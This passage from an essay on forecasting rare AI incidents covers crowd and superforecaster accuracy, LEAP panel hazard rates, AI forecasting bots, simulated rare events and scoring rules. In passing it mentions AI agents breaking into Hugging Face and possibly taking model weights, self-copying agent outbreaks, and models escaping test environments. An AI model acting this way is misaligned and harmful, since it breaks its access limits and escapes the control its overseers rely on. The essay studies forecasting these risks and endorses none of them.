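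The same forecasters did react to the news in other ways. Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020* reported that they raised their estimate of a US recession that year from 18% in January to 36% in March. Later in the pandemic, Tetlock argued that superforecasters had often been more accurate than scientists. In Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*, he credited the experts with warning about the basic danger but thought they were slower to adapt afterwards. That fits a general pattern in which crowds do better once an event is under way and data arrive daily.

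Forecasts of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine were more accurate than the superforecasters' forecasts on COVID-19. The Metaculus forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, giving squared errors of 0.44 and 0.09. The superforecasters' squared errors on COVID-19 were 0.94 a month before the outcome and 0.76 a week before it.

There were good reasons for the difference. Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, so an invasion was a larger case of something familiar, and anyone could see satellite pictures of its troops building up near the border. An AI agent incident might resemble either case. Several near misses came before the break-in at Hugging Face, but outsiders did not know about the most important ones.

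### What the 2026 panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members gave the forecasts quoted earlier for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If the event does happen, experts and superforecasters thought there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031 and an even chance that it would happen by 2035.

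These answers imply a rough yearly hazard rate. For experts, the chance by the end of 2031 is 62% × 25%, or 15.5%, and the chance by the end of 2035 is 31%. If S is the chance that the event has not yet happened, the average hazard over a period is:

hazard = ln(S at the start ÷ S at the end) ÷ number of years

| Period | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 3.1% a year | 3.5% a year |
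| 2032 to 2035 | 5.1% a year | 6.0% a year |
| 2036 to 2050 | 4.0% a year | 5.2% a year |

The public's 35% works out at about 1.8% a year if the risk is steady.

The table is only approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. For example, three experts might put the chance of the event happening by 2050 at 10%, 60% and 90%, and the chance of it happening by 2031, if it happens by 2050, at 50%, 25% and 10% respectively. The medians are 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. But multiplying each expert's two estimates gives 5%, 15% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

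The event also combines different kinds of harm and different causes. No cyber event on Johansmeyer's list cost as much as $100 billion, but a single accident could kill 50 people, so most of the near-term probability may come from deaths. The panel most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Only some of these cases would involve agents acting without instructions, so the hazard for a loss-of-control incident must be lower than the table shows.

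Another group of experts was far more worried. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The risks overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but dangerous capabilities alone got 21.5%. That is more than LEAP's figure for all causes by the end of 2031, even though this group's death threshold was a million and LEAP's was 50. The group's definition of catastrophe also included "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", which is vague enough to explain part of the gap.

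In LEAP, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released them.

### Small crowds on specific incidents

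Far fewer people forecast the details of a single AI incident than forecast a pandemic. The COVID-19 question attracted 831 forecasters, while 14 people answered when Metaculus asked whether anyone would confirm that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had taken OpenAI's model weights. The market on AI self-replication was about as small.

If forecasters made independent errors, the median of 14 estimates would be nearly eight times as noisy as the median of 831. Two new forecasters can also move the smaller group's median a lot, even when there have been no new events. Suppose the middle four of 14 estimates are 3%, 4%, 10% and 12%, which gives a median of 7%. If two more forecasters join and both estimate 1%, the median falls to 3.5%.

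Final forecasts are a poor test of how well larger crowds predict. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) had 132 forecasters and ended 2024 at 0.4%, just before it resolved No. By then, the forecast mostly reflected that nothing had happened yet. The forecasts made in 2023, with 15 months left, are a more useful test.

Crowds also contradict each other. Metaculus forecasters have given a 40% chance that an AI malfunction will kill at least 1,000 people or cost $200 billion before 2032. LEAP's forecasts imply a 16% to 18% chance of a much smaller event over the same period. A forecaster with two such estimates should treat the gap between them as the minimum uncertainty.

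### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions, so they could in principle fill the gap left by small crowds. They are also now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second.

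Most questions in these contests have many precedents. Typical examples from spring 2026, according to Metaculus, were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sound advice for most questions, but it would make a bot more likely to miss a first incident.

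The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) makes a stronger case. Half of the questions in ForecastBench, the institute's continuing comparison of forecasters, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment about "novel, one-off events". In July 2026, one AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median on them for the first time. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and the difference was within the margin of error.

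*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined what those market questions measure. Forecasters see the market's price before they answer, so someone could do well by copying it. Of 527 entries, none clearly beat the price after a correction for the number of tests, and 442 did worse. The AI system and the superforecasters came closest. About half of the questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the market had nearly settled them already. Without seeing the price, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Matching a well-informed market is useful, but a new kind of agent incident is likely to have a thin market or none.

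Testing on past events would give faster answers, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the forecast date can leak into such tests in many ways, and that good scores may not carry over to real forecasting.

#### Rare events in simulated worlds

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, dealt with the shortage of rare events by simulating cities in a version of the computer game SimCity. They paused each city, asked 24 AI models to forecast what would happen next, and then restarted it 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster struck in 15 runs, its true chance was about 1.5%, and they could score the forecast against that figure instead of a single outcome.

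On 940 questions about events with a chance of 5% or less, every model guessed too high. The true chances averaged 1.5%, while the models' averages ranged from 5% to 30%. None did better than answering 5% every time, though that comparison is a little unfair because the 5% rule relied on knowing that all the events were rare. Sixteen of the models beat a base rate taken from other cities, which is a reference class forecast. More capable models overestimated less. The researchers asked for the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

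The models made the opposite mistake with quantities that can grow, and underestimated them. When Lee and colleagues tested the models on old US measles records, the number of cases 20 weeks ahead was above the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, when it should have been no more than 25%. An AI forecaster might therefore overestimate the chance that an outbreak of self-copying agents starts and underestimate how far it would spread.

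In another game, the models received a new fact and could revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, they revised them in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. A forecaster who asks an AI system how to react to a near miss should probably trust the direction of the suggested change more than its size.

No contest so far has shown that people or AI systems can reliably forecast events of a new kind. In tournaments, forecasters have shown skill on questions about moderately likely events. The simulations contain rare events but not really new ones, because the rules of the game stay the same.

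### How to use and score these forecasts

A crowd forecast deserves the most weight when the question resolves within about a year, the probability is between 10% and 90%, and many people have answered recently. When the crowd is small or the probability is tiny, its forecast is better treated as one more opinion. For example, if a forecaster's own estimate is 20% and a crowd of 14 gives 7%, the odds are 0.25 and 0.075. If the forecaster makes a judgment call to give the crowd a third of the weight in a geometric average of the odds, the result is 0.25^(2/3) × 0.075^(1/3), or 0.17, which is a probability of about 14%.

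Question writers can partly answer Taleb's objection by asking for the probability of losses of several sizes, such as $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion. The answers show how quickly the forecaster thinks the probability falls as losses grow. They won't establish the shape of the extreme tail, where nobody has data.

It also helps to make separate forecasts for different conditions. Taleb and colleagues point out that a forecast can lead people to act in ways that make it wrong. If a company closes a security hole because forecasters gave a 40% chance of a break-in, and no break-in follows, the forecast may still have been right. Separate forecasts with and without the fix would make this clearer, although only one of them can be tested. The LEAP panel answered some questions this way. Its median expert gave a 0.08% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity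 by 2030 if progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid.

Scoring should include every question on a list fixed in advance. After a disaster, journalists look for the people who predicted it, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is misleading. It compares a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who always guessed 2.5 units too high. The extremist's average error was about four times as large over all 10,000 cases, but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). The same problem affects the COVID-19 and Ukraine examples, which are famous because the events happened. A fair test would include the epidemics that died out and the troop build-ups that ended peacefully.

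The Brier score penalizes errors about rare events too lightly. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%, the error adds (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to the expected penalty. Saying 51% for a fair coin adds the same amount. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the first error adds about 180 times as much as the second. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for tiny probabilities for this reason, and Lee and colleagues used a version of it in their simulations. However, a single event can dominate the total, and anyone who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty.

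No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 2% likely happen about 2% of the time. If they give 2% to each of 50 incidents and one happens, the observed rate matches the forecast, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.05% to 11%. A tester would need about 900 independent questions to have an 80% chance of noticing that a forecaster's 1% events really happen 2% of the time. Agent incidents are also not independent. One flaw in a popular tool could make 20 questions resolve yes in the same week, and a single misjudgment would make the forecaster look terrible.

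The best alternative is to score people on related events that are common enough to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to forecasters who do well. For agents, the questions could cover how often models escape their test environments or how many break-ins developers disclose each quarter. LEAP already has one such question, on the cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI. Its median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Repeated misses on common events are a good reason to discount a person's 1% forecast for an unprecedented one, though being right about cybercrime losses would not prove that someone can forecast an outbreak of self-copying agents.
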